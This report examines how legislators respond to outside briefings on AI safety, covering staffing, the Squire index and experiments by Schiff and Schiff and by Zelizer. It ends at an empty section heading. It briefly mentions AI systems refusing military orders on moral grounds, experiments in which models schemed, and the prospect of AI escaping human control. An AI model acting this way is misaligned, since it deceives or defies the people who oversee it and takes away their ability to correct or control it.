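# How legislators take up technical briefings on AI safety from outside experts

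## What a briefing is and how a legislature takes it up

A briefing is a meeting, webinar or short document in which someone explains a subject to a legislator or the legislator's staff. In recent years researchers, think tanks and campaign groups have briefed members of the US Congress, US state legislatures and the UK Parliament on the risks of advanced AI. Some briefings cover present-day matters such as facial recognition or deepfakes. Others cover catastrophic risk, which is the possibility that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) or a future superintelligence (AI that would far exceed humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) could escape human control or do harm on the scale of a pandemic or nuclear war.

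Very little research exists on briefings about catastrophic risk, and most of it comes from the people who gave the briefings. The rest of the evidence concerns AI policy in general, or legislatures dealing with other subjects.

### Why legislators rely on outsiders

A legislator votes on far more subjects than one person can study, and AI alone is now a lot to keep up with. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* reports under 200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025, and Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports more than 1,500 for the 2026 session. AI also covers many different subjects. At a congressional roundtable in April 2026, described in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) on Representative Min's website, one member worried about federal workers feeding sensitive data to chatbots, another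 about pornographic images of real people, and another about AI systems refusing military orders on moral grounds.

Legislators also have little time. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) classes ten state legislatures as full-time, 26 as hybrid and 14 as part-time. According to NCSL's *Full- and Part-Time Legislatures* (2021), members in the full-time group spend about 84% of a full-time job on legislative work, and members in the part-time group 57%. Both figures include time spent on constituents' problems and election campaigns. The political scientist Peverill Squire (2017) notes that Wyoming's constitution allows its legislature 40 working days in odd years and 20 in even ones.

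Few legislators have many staff. Chang (2014), in *State legislator pay, by state*, reports an average of 8.9 staff per member in full-time state legislatures, 3.1 in hybrid ones and 1.2 in part-time ones. Congress has about 15,000 staff by NCSL's count, or roughly 28 for each of its 535 members, but even these aides are stretched. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, discusses 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus held with congressional staff in May and June 2023 while working with the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. The typical aide had many priorities and no time to learn about AI, but strongly wanted somebody to explain it.

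*Can Congress Do Policy Analysis?* (Patashnik and Peck, 2014) describes legislators who are busy with fundraising and constituents and who rely on cues, following the position of a better-informed colleague instead of studying the matter themselves. But Patashnik and Peck also give a selfish reason for wanting real analysis, because a member who knows what a policy will do is less likely to suffer an embarrassing surprise. Chatbots have lately become an alternative to the outside expert. Some Kansas lawmakers told reporters that they ask chatbots to summarize bills before a vote or to supply background on unfamiliar issues (Startland News, *Kansas lawmakers tasking AI chatbots in the Statehouse*, 2026).

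### Channels, briefers and content

An email costs almost nothing to send to thousands of offices, and the sender can count the clicks. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, used email this way to invite state legislators to a webinar on AI. A private meeting is slower, but it lets a legislator ask basic questions without an audience. A staff briefing is given to an aide, often a junior one, who may not pass the matter on to the member. Committee testimony is public and usually by invitation, so the committee's leaders have a large say in whom their colleagues hear. Help with drafting bears most directly on the text of the law. Many of the aides Orpheus met asked for draft legislation, and Orpheus concluded that people take visitors more seriously when they bring some.

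Academics, think tanks, campaigners and companies all use these channels. Any of them can be what political scientists call a policy entrepreneur, a person or group that invests time and money in getting a problem or solution onto the political agenda. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) argue in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that credible academics can help keep support for an AI bill bipartisan, while civil rights groups or technology executives can provoke the opposing party. Companies have the most people, with one count putting the number of federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024 at 299. García Martínez (2026) quotes this figure in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* as a reason for campaigners to see lawmakers in person.

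García Martínez works for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Her earlier account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), describes what goes into one of its 45-minute briefings. She begins with a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and she shows the list of signatories. A stranger who claims that AI could wipe out humanity has to prove it on the spot, but legislators who see that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed a warning want to know why. She then explains that developers train AI systems rather than write their behaviour line by line, so even experts understand little of how the systems work. She also draws on experiments in which models schemed, on opinion polls and press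 cuttings, and on a comparison with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must demonstrate safety first. She ends with a request, which for ControlAI has meant a signature on a campaign statement. After one parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", she began raising practical next steps earlier.

Briefers differ over how bluntly to describe the worst case. Orpheus included loss of control in a longer list of dangers and seldom stressed it, but would stress it more if doing the meetings again. The contents of briefings otherwise vary little, partly because campaigners share materials. For example, Torres (2026) used materials from ControlAI and another campaign group, PauseAI, to make a printable briefing that contains expert warnings, capability trends, incidents, polling and a policy framework.

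### Six stages of uptake

Uptake is what a legislator does with a briefing. It can be divided into six stages, each with a sign that an outsider could observe.

| Stage | What happens | Observable sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | Someone in the office notices the message | A click on a link |
| Engagement | The legislator or an aide gives it time | A meeting |
| Belief | The legislator changes their mind about the facts or about a proposal | A changed answer to the same question |
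| Public position | The legislator makes a commitment that others can see | A signature on a statement |
| Bill text | A legislator puts the idea into legal language | A clause in a bill or amendment |
| Law | The legislature enacts it | A statute |

This scheme resembles an earlier one by Landry, Amara and Lamari. Their *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (2001) asked 1,129 Canadian social scientists how far their research had progressed among practitioners through six stages: transmission, cognition, reference, effort, influence and application. Earlier studies had combined such stages into a single score. Landry and colleagues compared each stage with the one before it, and found that the main barrier was getting the research to practitioners at all. The respondents were judging their own influence, so the results call for some caution, but the stage-by-stage comparison is the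 right method for briefings too.

Success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next, because the obstacles change. A click takes an aide a second, a signature puts a legislator's reputation at stake, and a statute needs a majority. Many of the aides Orpheus met seemed sincerely worried about extinction but had no plan to do anything about it, and were glad that someone else was thinking about it. About a tenth of the offices were considering introducing their own bill or taking a central part in someone else's. FPF's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked 210 state bills that could affect private AI developers and users, of which 20 passed. In the UK, lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026) reports that an MP who supports ControlAI tabled an amendment in March 2026, drafted with the group's input, to let ministers order the shutdown of AI systems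 in an emergency. By early May the House of Commons had not yet considered the amendment, and it may never become law.

A gain at an early stage can also come from offices that will go no further. A catchier subject line might double the clicks on an email by attracting mildly curious offices that would never have taken a meeting.

Signs of uptake can be hard to interpret. García Martínez and Orpheus both warn that legislators and their aides are polite to visitors whatever they think of them, so a pleasant meeting shows only engagement. A signature is stronger evidence, but a member may sign because a trusted colleague did. Legislators can also cite an expert to justify a view they already held. Scholars call this symbolic use, and *Knowledge in process?*, an article on research and local health policy, notes that it does not fit directly on the ladder. Real uptake need not follow the order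 of the table, since a member can take a public position first and learn the arguments later, when they have to defend it.

Belief is the hardest stage to observe because someone has to ask legislators what they believe. When Jacobson and colleagues emailed a survey on AI to 7,355 state legislators, 129 offices answered, about 2%. The political scientist Adam Zelizer avoided this problem by working inside a legislature. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes briefing about 75 legislators on real bills. He briefed each legislator on four bills, picked at random from a set of 16, so he could compare legislators' positions on bills with and without a briefing. No briefer on AI safety has published anything comparable.

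### Legislative professionalism and the Squire index

Political scientists describe a legislature's resources in terms of legislative professionalism, meaning how closely it resembles a full-time, well-paid and well-staffed body. The advocacy group Common Cause (2022) points out that the term refers to capacity and career, not members' competence.

The usual measure is the Squire index, which compares a state with the US Congress. Squire (2023), in *A Squire Index Update*, explains how he calculates it. He divides the state's legislative pay, its days in session and its staff per member by the corresponding figures for Congress, and takes the mean of the three ratios:

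Squire index = (pay ratio + session-day ratio + staff ratio) ÷ 3

A score of 1.00 means parity with Congress. Suppose a state pays its legislators 40% of a congressional salary, meets for half as many days and has 15% as many staff per member. Its score is the average of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.15, which is 0.35. In the 2021 edition, California, Pennsylvania, New York, Massachusetts and Michigan had the highest scores, and New Hampshire, Wyoming, North Dakota, Montana and Utah had the lowest. The scores change slowly, and the 2021 scores correlate at 0.83 with those from 1979.

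Another invented state, with ratios of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.50, also scores 0.35 but has more than three times as many staff per member. That difference may matter more than the score to someone hoping to brief an aide. Bowen and Greene have objected on similar grounds to studying professionalism only through a combined index.

The index does not measure what staff do, whether any of them understand AI, or how much work members do between sessions. The session-day figure is noisy because some states report working days, some report calendar days, and some give only the dates on which the session opened and closed. A state's score can also rise when its own calendar has not changed, because the index compares its session days with those of Congress, and both houses of Congress sometimes meet for fewer days than they did in past decades.

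The index does not transfer directly to the UK Parliament, because the research behind it compares American states with one another. Dividing an MP's pay, sitting days and staff by the congressional figures would produce a number with no established meaning. Westminster also differs from Congress in that ministers sit in Parliament and control most of the time for legislation, party discipline is stricter, and most members of the House of Lords draw no salary. Even the staff ratio would mislead. García Martínez reports that a typical MP's team has three to five people, but many of them work mainly on constituency matters.

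### Three meanings of legislator experience

An "experienced" legislator can mean one who has spent years in office, one who has a personal background in the subject, or one whose state has already legislated on AI. A first-term legislator who is a computer scientist, in a state with no AI laws, is experienced only in the second sense.

Long service, a technical background and a state's earlier laws probably have different effects. Long service teaches a member how to move a bill, and perhaps whom to ignore. A technical background makes a briefing easier to follow and can spread its reach, since legislators with science degrees often serve as trusted sources for their colleagues (Rutgers, 2024). García Martínez found that a background in computer science, or a child who works in technology, shaped a meeting more than party did, and that seniority sometimes did too. A state's earlier laws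 reflect the experience of the legislature rather than of the individual member. The advice to target "less experienced policymakers" in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) is based on this measure, though a reader could easily take the phrase to mean newcomers.

### Two expectations about capacity

One view is that staff replace outside briefers, so a well-staffed legislature should be less open to them. Berkman (2001), in *Legislative professionalism and the demand for groups*, argues that legislatures need less information from lobbyists as they professionalize, and that interest groups are less effective in more professional legislatures. This fits research that Squire reviews, which finds that less professional legislatures are more likely to copy bills from elsewhere and that bureaucrats have a larger part in writing their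 legislation.

The opposite answer is that someone needs time to read the email and take the meeting. Squire's review also contains evidence for this, since members of more professional legislatures answer more constituent emails and introduce more bills on scientific subjects. The Schiffs' experiment also found more engagement from professional legislatures.

The two answers may apply to different stages of uptake, so they conflict less than they seem to. Spare staff make attention and engagement more likely, but they can also check a briefer's claims, consult other experts and write their own clause, which leaves the briefer with less influence over the text. In a legislature with hardly any staff, most briefers may never get a reply, but the one who does could end up supplying the bill. Testing this would take data on both engagement and bill text from the same legislatures, with staff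 counted separately from pay and session length.

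## An email experiment on AI with 7,300 state legislative offices

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed every state legislator in the United States, about 7,300 offices, with information about AI and an invitation to a webinar. They randomly varied the emails' content and recorded which offices responded. The experiment concerned AI policy in general and did not test warnings of catastrophe. Both researchers were then finishing doctorates and now co-direct a research lab on AI governance at Purdue University. Daniel Schiff first reported the results in his 2022 dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI*, and the journal article followed in 2023.

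### Six emails and one webinar

Schiff and Schiff worked with an organization they describe only as a leading non-partisan AI think tank. Each office received one of six emails, which combined three kinds of content with two issue frames. The competition frame stressed the economic and geopolitical side of AI, and the ethics frame stressed its social and ethical side.

| Content | Competition frame | Ethics frame |
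| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrative | A story, for example about growing competition between the US and China | A story, for example about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition |
| Expert information | Neutral facts about AI, with a fact sheet | Neutral facts about AI, with a fact sheet |
| Organizational background (control) | Basic information about the think tank, with a link to its website | Basic information about the think tank, with a link to its website |

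Offices in the control group also received an invitation from a think tank, so the experiment measures what a narrative or a fact sheet adds to such an invitation, not the effect of the invitation itself. Every office heard about the same organization, so the results may not hold for a campaign group or a company.

Because the experiment crossed three kinds of content with two frames, the researchers could use every email to test the effects of both. If the six groups were equal in size, each contained about 1,200 offices. Combining the two frames would then let them compare about 2,400 narrative emails with about 2,400 of each other kind, and combining the three kinds of content would let them compare about 3,650 emails under each frame.

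All six emails invited the office to a webinar for state legislators, which the Schiffs hosted in December 2021. The Schiffs measured engagement by whether someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Their term "engagement" therefore covers the first two stages of uptake, which this report calls attention and engagement.

The researchers also pre-registered the study, recording their hypotheses before they had the results. The main question was whether narratives could win policymakers' attention as effectively as expert information, even on a technical subject. There was good reason to doubt it, because governments were trying to get more technical expertise on AI by launching task forces, funding fellowships and rotating people between industry, universities and the civil service.

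### Narratives against expert information

Schiff and Schiff found that, compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and narratives raised it by 34%. They concluded only that narratives were as effective as expert information. Their 2024 summary of the study gives the gain from narratives as 30%, close to the 28% for expert information.

The choice between an ethics frame and a competition frame made no difference to engagement either, and this held in both parties. The Schiffs had not expected this, because much official discussion treated AI as a tool of innovation. In his dissertation, Schiff had found that federal policy discourse paid a good deal of attention to social and ethical questions, but partly in a superficial way that put innovation and geopolitical rivalry first. State legislators were apparently more open to ethics than that discourse would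 suggest. However, every email carried one frame or the other, so the experiment cannot show whether both frames helped equally or neither had any effect.

The narrative and control emails differed in their links as well as their text. Narrative emails linked to a story about AI, while control emails linked to the think tank's website. A busy reader may prefer a page about AI to a page about an organization, regardless of the email's text. Webinar registrations would be a fairer comparison because every email advertised the same webinar.

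### What a 28% gain amounts to

Both gains are relative, so their practical size depends on the control group's response rate. Schiff and Schiff do not give that rate in their abstract or their 2024 summary. The table below is based on invented control rates and an assumed 2,400 offices in each group.

| Invented control rate | Control offices engaging | With expert information (+28%) | With a narrative (+34%) |
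| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 24 | 31 | 32 |
| 5% | 120 | 154 | 161 |
| 20% | 480 | 614 | 643 |

If 1% of offices click a link in the control email, a think tank that added a story would gain eight more clicks from 2,400 offices, compared with 163 more if the control rate is 20%. Either gain might be worthwhile, since a story takes little effort to write, but only the larger one would much change how many legislators hear about AI. The 2% response rate to the researchers' follow-up survey is a poor guide to the real click rate, because answering a survey takes far longer than clicking.

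The same invented figures help in judging the claim that narratives and expert information worked equally well. In EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Pilot Studies*, a methods guide that the Schiffs wrote with a colleague, they give a rule for the smallest true difference that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting. It is 2.8 times the standard error, which is a measure of how much an estimate would vary by chance. For two groups of equal size and a yes-or-no outcome, this gives approximately:

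Smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the average engagement rate in the two groups and n is the number of offices in each. In the 5% row of the table, p is about 0.066 and n is 2,400, so the smallest detectable difference is 2.0 percentage points, or 48 offices. In that row, the narrative emails engaged only seven more offices than the expert emails. The experiment would probably have missed a true advantage of 20 or 30 offices for either kind of email. With numbers like these, it would be evidence against a large advantage for either kind, but it could not show that the two were equally effective.

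### Who clicked

The emails went to legislative offices, and the click data don't show whether a legislator or an aide clicked. *Do More Professionalized Legislatures Discriminate Less?* (Landgrave and Weller, 2020) analysed thousands of emails from an earlier study of how legislators treat constituents. It found that replies were more likely to come from staff in more professional legislatures. If webinar invitations follow the same pattern, many of the clicks in California came from aides and many in Wyoming came from the legislators themselves.

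An aide's click can still be useful because it may lead to a meeting. Landgrave (2021) notes in his dissertation on Arizona, California, Indiana and New Mexico that legislative staff research policy and schedule meetings with interest groups. But he also found that networks among state legislative staff do not influence how members vote, contrary to earlier research on Congress. That is some reason to doubt that what one aide learns at a webinar will spread to other offices and change votes there.

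Some clicks may have come from security software, which many organizations use to check the links in incoming emails. The software opens the links, and a tracking system can record this as a click. Random assignment should spread these clicks evenly across the six emails, where they would mostly make the percentage gains look smaller than they were. They are more likely to distort comparisons between states, because a well-funded legislature may have stricter filters. Registration and attendance figures largely avoid this problem.

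### Why professional legislatures responded more

Offices in more professional legislatures engaged more with both narratives and expert information. The Schiffs randomized which email each office received, so within any group of states, the difference in engagement between narrative and control emails is an effect of the email. A difference between states such as California and Wyoming could come from anything that distinguishes them, not only how professional their legislatures are.

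Staffing is the obvious possible explanation. Common Cause reports that most New Mexico legislators have no staff of their own and get help mainly during the legislative session. Outside the session, then, members may have to deal with an email about a webinar themselves. But professional legislatures tend to be in large, rich states, which also have more technology companies, more universities working on AI and more press coverage of both. If those factors explained the offices' interest, hiring aides in New Mexico would do little to increase interest in AI webinars there.

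Timing may also have affected the results. Most part-time legislatures hold their regular sessions in the first half of the year, and the Schiffs ran their experiment at the end of one. Offices in year-round legislatures were more likely to have staff at work then. Sending the same emails in February would help separate the effect of limited capacity from that of bad timing.

The comparison also provides much less information than 7,300 independent cases would, because professionalism is a property of a legislature and there are only about 50 legislatures. They also account for very unequal numbers of emails. New Hampshire, which has one of the lowest scores on the Squire index, has 424 legislators, while California has 120. If New Hampshire's members ignored the email for some local reason, that could look like an effect of low professionalism in a simple analysis of individual offices.

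Responses to the follow-up survey differed slightly in the other direction. Jacobson and colleagues report that the offices that responded came from states with an average Squire score of 0.20, slightly below the 0.22 average for all legislators, and that nobody in California, Texas or New Jersey answered. With so few answers the gap means little, but it gives no sign that professional legislatures were more interested. One possible explanation is that aides can click on a fact sheet without asking anyone, but hesitate to fill in a questionnaire about their employer's opinions. That would fit the idea that professional legislatures responded more to the emails because they had more people to read them.

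### Why states without AI laws responded more

Legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws were also more likely to engage. This seems to conflict with the result on professionalism, because well-resourced legislatures are often the first to legislate on a new technology. California's legislature, for example, is professional but has already passed an AI law, so the two results imply opposite effects on its engagement.

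Both patterns can hold at once, because many states have one characteristic without the other. Jacobson and colleagues list the AI measures that state legislatures passed from 2019 to 2022. By the end of 2021, 12 states had passed 17 of them. The table sorts the five most and five least professional legislatures in 2021 by whether their state appears on that list.

| | AI measure passed by the end of 2021 | None passed |
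| --- | --- | --- |
| Most professional | California, New York | Pennsylvania, Massachusetts, Michigan |
| Least professional | Utah | New Hampshire, Wyoming, North Dakota, Montana |

Idaho, Mississippi and Vermont had passed AI measures too, so early lawmaking was not limited to large professional legislatures. Both of the Schiffs' findings would predict a strong response from Pennsylvania, Massachusetts and Michigan, and a weak one from Utah. For the other states in the table, the two findings would predict opposite responses.

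Where professionalism and early lawmaking go together, the overlap tends to make both patterns look weaker than they are. Suppose, with invented rates, that offices in professional legislatures engage at 12% where the state has no AI law and 8% where it has one, and that offices elsewhere engage at 7% and 3%. Professionalism then adds five percentage points to engagement. If 70% of professional legislatures have AI laws and only 30% of the others do, the average rates are 9.2% and 5.8%, a gap of 3.4 points. An analysis has to account for both characteristics to recover the full five points.

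A state's earlier lawmaking on AI is a less clear measure. The list includes a 2019 Alabama resolution commending the state's growing AI industry and a Mississippi act on a computer science curriculum that includes AI. Only a few of the items regulate anything. Jacobson and colleagues also leave out self-driving vehicles, on which 47 states considered around 650 bills between 2017 and 2022 and passed about 60. Counting those as AI laws would produce a very different set of experienced states. Langehennig and Roney make a similar complaint in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, that existing measures of state AI policy count bills without distinguishing what they do.

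The Schiffs interpret the result as showing that legislators who know less about AI want to know more. The result could also reflect how much help was already available to legislators. New York, Vermont and Alabama had all set up commissions to study AI by the end of 2019, so their legislators had another source of information. They may also have been receiving more invitations from AI groups and growing tired of them. The distinction matters to briefers because legislators who have had enough general introductions might still welcome help with a particular clause of a bill.

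### The authors' dilemma

Schiff and Schiff conclude from the two state-level findings that policy entrepreneurs with limited resources will get the best response from professional legislatures, but that the legislatures with the least access to information arguably need it most. They therefore qualify their advice to target less experienced policymakers with a warning that legislatures without resources may be difficult to reach, and they recommend further experiments.

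Briefers hardly need to choose among legislatures when they use email, because they can write to every office. They do have to choose when each legislature takes money or days of work, as when a briefer travels to a state capital to meet members in person. The experiment is a poor guide to that choice, because a legislator who ignores mass email might welcome a visit. A member with no aide to sort the inbox could well be harder to reach by email than a California legislator but easier to reach by telephone.

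A response from a legislature with few staff may also be more useful to a briefer. The Schiffs' measure counts every click equally, so it shows where outreach gets noticed but not where it does the most good.

### From clicks in 2021 to briefings in 2026

The Schiffs sent their emails about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when AI had low salience and an invitation to learn about it was a novelty. State legislatures introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, according to a count that Jacobson and colleagues cite. Langehennig and Roney have since identified 3,124. Legislators now have more reason to open an email about AI, but they also receive far more of them, so the control rate could have moved either way. The comparison between states is probably the most out of date, because far fewer states must now lack AI legislation, and those that do may be unusual in other respects.

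Party differences may also have grown. Jacobson and colleagues argue that the early bipartisan period in AI policy has been ending. Even in 2021, equal interest in an ethics email did not guarantee equal support for a bill. An office could click on the story of Robert Williams and still oppose any new rules on biased algorithms. That year Colorado's legislators divided along party lines over AI in insurance pricing, in a debate that centred on racial discrimination.

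In their 2024 summary, Schiff and Schiff call narratives "at least as persuasive as expert information". This claims more than they measured. They recorded clicks, registrations and attendance, which don't show whether anyone changed their mind. They did not compare legislators' beliefs before and after the webinar, or follow the bills and votes of the offices that responded. A busy person might open a link because of a good story but need a fact sheet to write an amendment, and the experiment could not have detected this.

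Applying the results to briefings on catastrophic risk is a further extrapolation, because police did arrest Robert Williams, while a story about humanity losing control of a superintelligence describes something that has not happened. Such a story might attract more clicks because it is startling, or fewer because it resembles science fiction. Researchers could test this at little expense by adding two versions of the email to the existing six, one with a story about loss of control and one with neutral facts about it.

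The Schiffs have continued to work on related questions. The follow-up survey asked legislators to rank expert information against examples and stories as resources, but Jacobson and colleagues do not report the ranking. Kaylyn Schiff (2024) lists an experiment in progress on narratives and facts in campaigns for walking, cycling and other active transportation. Daniel Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists no repeat of the email experiment. The closest items are two conference papers from 2025, one on generative AI in political outreach and the other on the AI policies that members of South Korea's National Assembly prefer. He also has a US National Science Foundation grant until 2028 to study how research on AI and jobs influences stakeholders' beliefs and regulatory preferences.

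## Experiments that gave legislators research on other subjects

The AI email experiment tracked legislators' responses only up to a webinar. Experiments on other subjects have tracked legislators' public positions and the text of bills. These experiments dealt with problems whose existence is not in dispute, such as gaps in veterans' benefits, child welfare and drug addiction. They are therefore better evidence of how legislators handle a briefing than of how they would respond to a warning about superintelligence.

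### Fifteen minutes on four bills

Adam Zelizer came closest to testing whether a briefing changes a legislator's position. In 2015, as a doctoral student, he was an unpaid intern for the Veterans Caucus of a southern state legislature that he does not name. A caucus is an informal group of members who share an interest, usually from both parties, and it has no formal power over bills. According to his dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Zelizer wrote one-page reports on 16 pending veterans' bills and asked 76 of the chamber's 99 members for a meeting, and all 76 accepted.

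Zelizer briefed each legislator for about 15 minutes on four randomly chosen bills, explaining the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost. One bill concerned a state scholarship that students lost after completing 120 credit hours. Students training as military officers reached the limit early because they take extra courses, and the bill would have exempted those courses at a cost of a little over $200,000 a year. Zelizer told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and he did not discuss what other politicians or interest groups thought of them.

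The experiment covered 76 legislators and 16 bills, which made 1,216 legislator-bill pairs, 304 with a briefing and 912 without. Every legislator had some bills with a briefing and some without, so a member who signs every bill could not distort the result. The outcome was cosponsorship, which means publicly adding one's name to a colleague's bill. This counts as a public position, though it takes little effort.

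Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills that Zelizer had briefed them on and 8.1% of those that he had not. The difference is 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6), a relative increase of more than 60%. The briefings added one cosponsor for about every 19 bills explained, or roughly every five meetings, since each meeting covered four bills.

Some of the gain could have come from legislators just learning that a bill existed. Zelizer checked this by looking separately at the bills that later reached the floor, which every member would have heard of anyway. The gain was about the same for those bills (5.8 points) as for the rest (5.2). So the content of the briefings probably mattered, although the experiment cannot separate the effect of the facts from the effect of a visitor coming to discuss those four bills in particular.

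One of the 16 bills contained a drafting error serious enough that powerful lobbyists opposed it, and Zelizer's briefing on it was critical. Among legislators who had not heard the briefing, 78% cosponsored the bill and 93% voted for it. Cosponsorship was 16 points lower and votes in favor were 17 points lower among those who had heard it. These figures are rough because only about a quarter of the 76 legislators heard the briefing and Zelizer singled out the bill after the fact. He finds it reassuring that legislators cared about a flaw. But the sponsor had corrected the error by the time of the vote, so some legislators may have acted on outdated information.

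### Why like-minded legislators moved most

The briefings worked best on legislators who already tended to agree with a bill's sponsor. Zelizer measured agreement by how many of the sponsor's other bills a legislator had signed. At the average level of agreement, a briefing raised cosponsorship from 5.1% to 10.7%, and at low levels it had almost no effect. This pattern is less certain than the main result because it is clear only when he measures agreement in the same session as the briefings. When he uses the previous session, which the briefings could not have affected, the estimate is smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

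It is tempting to put this down to motivated reasoning, the habit of accepting evidence that suits one's views and finding fault with the rest. Zelizer cites work by Baekgaard and colleagues (2017) suggesting that partisan lawmakers draw different conclusions from the same facts. He also cites Sheffer and colleagues (2017), who found a range of cognitive biases among elected politicians. But his own result has a simpler explanation, which he sets out in a small model. A legislator dislikes a bill for being far from what they want and also for being hard to predict:

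Expected value of a bill = −(distance)² − uncertainty

Distance is the gap between the legislator's ideal policy and what they expect the bill to do, and uncertainty is the variance of that expectation. The bill's value to the legislator is minus the squared distance minus the uncertainty, and they are likely to sign once it passes some threshold. In an invented example, the threshold is −0.10 and a briefing cuts uncertainty from 0.08 to 0.04. For a sympathetic legislator at a distance of 0.2, the value rises from −0.12 to −0.08, and they sign. For an unsympathetic one at a distance of 0.6, it rises from −0.44 to −0.40, and they do not. Their decisions differ even though both learned the same amount from the briefing and neither distorted the evidence.

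Strong motivated reasoning would make briefings backfire, leaving opponents more opposed. Zelizer found no clear sign of this, but his data could not have ruled out a small backfire. Each legislator had only four briefed bills, so an effect on a single legislator had to approach 50 points to be statistically significant.

Other experiments that Zelizer reviews suggest that information about voters can substantially change how legislators vote on contested bills. Butler and Nickerson (2011) told state legislators what their constituents thought of a tax proposal, and some became up to 50 points more likely to vote against a tax cut that their constituents opposed. Bergan (2009) found that emails from a grassroots campaign raised votes for a smoke-free workplace bill by 8 to 14 points. When a briefer presents opinion polls as well as technical findings, as ControlAI does, the polls may therefore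 influence legislators more than the findings do.

### Cue-taking between officemates

Zelizer ran another experiment in 2016, with 16 new bills and 81 legislators, to test whether briefing one legislator also influences others. Most members shared office suites, and their assistants sat together in a common room. Zelizer had a desk in one of these rooms and had noticed how much information the assistants exchanged. If he briefed one legislator on a bill and the officemate then became more likely to sign it, the officemate must have taken a cue. He combined the data from both years, which gave 2,080 pairs of a legislator and a bill.

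| Who received the briefing | Change in the legislator's cosponsorship (percentage points) | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The legislator only | +4.5 | 1.9 |
| The officemate only | +3.5 | 1.6 |
| Both | +11.8 | 2.9 |

By these figures, a cue was 79% as effective as a briefing. Zelizer puts it at about 60% in his Niskanen Center interview, and the standard errors are too large to tell which estimate is closer. The evidence also comes mostly from one year's experiment, the second, which he had designed to detect the effect of cues. When he analysed the first experiment alone, that effect was zero.

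Cues mattered only for bills that reached the floor, where they added 8.6 points, compared with 0.3 for bills that died in committee. Zelizer interprets this to mean that legislators look for guidance only when they have to vote. If so, briefing one well-placed member in January could affect other members' decisions in April.

In *Is Position-Taking Contagious?*, the published version of this study, Zelizer argues that cues and briefings reinforce each other, because their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. This is the least well supported of his findings. The raw cosponsorship rate was 20.8% for legislators who had only a briefing and 19.7% for those who had both, and the advantage of having both appears only after he adjusts for differences between bills and legislators.

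Earlier experimental studies had found little cue-taking between neighbouring offices in Congress or between ideologically similar legislators. The officemates in Zelizer's study, by contrast, had mostly chosen each other, often as friends, and always from the same party. *Expertise, Networks, and Influence in Congress* (Fong 2020) also suggests that the relationship matters. Fong studied members who joined a committee partway through a session and so gained expertise while little else changed. Colleagues who had often cosponsored the new committee member's bills then voted with that member about four more times per session. Since these pairs already agreed on 73% of votes, Fong regards this as a sizeable share of their remaining disagreements.

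### An intern and an advocate

Zelizer got his results while working inside the legislature, so outsiders cannot assume that they would do as well. He first asked the speaker's chief of staff for permission to start a caucus, learned that a veterans' caucus already existed, and offered it free labour. Party leaders and the bills' sponsors approved the experiment. He requested meetings as the caucus's staffer, and nobody refused.

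In the second experiment, Zelizer briefed some legislators on their bills, and an advocate for a veterans' interest group briefed others. According to Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials for "Is Position-Taking Contagious?"* (2018), his briefings raised cosponsorship by 4.4 points and the advocate's by 0.7. He concludes that the advocate had little effect, but the standard errors are 3.7 and 3.6 points, so the advocate could have had no effect or as much effect as he did. An experiment would need roughly 15 times as much data to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size.

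Legislators may still trust an advocate less than they trusted the caucus, because they know an advocate wants something. The caucus had members from both parties and had taken no position, which makes a source easier to trust. An outside expert may gain some of that trust by presenting to a caucus. Zelizer notes that most caucuses have no money or dedicated staff and rely on outside experts to give presentations. The equivalent in Westminster is the all-party parliamentary group.

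### Discussion across party lines

In Zelizer's third experiment, each bill's sponsor took the place of the briefer. The 16 first-term legislators in a Bipartisan Freshman Caucus proposed 45 bills they were willing to present to the group, and Zelizer randomly drew one per member for discussion. Only nine members came to the meetings, which left 25 bills in the experiment, nine of which had been drawn.

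This time, discussion raised cosponsorship among members of the other party by 4.4 points, from a base of 3.9%, but made no difference within the sponsor's own party. Zelizer had found that legislators were less likely to support a bill from the other party even when they were ideologically close to its sponsor. He thinks they knew less about such bills, so they learned more from a conversation. The most striking result, a jump from 10% to 38% among other-party members who attended, comes from only 47 observations. Zelizer also counted amendments and checked which bills passed, but there were too few bills to tell whether discussion affected either.

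Another bill shows how easily such support can collapse. A first-term Democrat presented the caucus with a proposal to require booster seats for children up to age twelve. Nobody at the meeting raised the possibility that voters might object, and a Republican who attended signed on as a cosponsor. Both chambers passed the bill. While it awaited the governor's signature, Tea Party activists attacked it as government interference in parenting, and the criticism spread to conservative radio and social media. The legislature recalled the bill and killed it. Nearly all Republicans now opposed it, and the Republican cosponsor withdrew his name.

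### Pairing researchers with congressional offices

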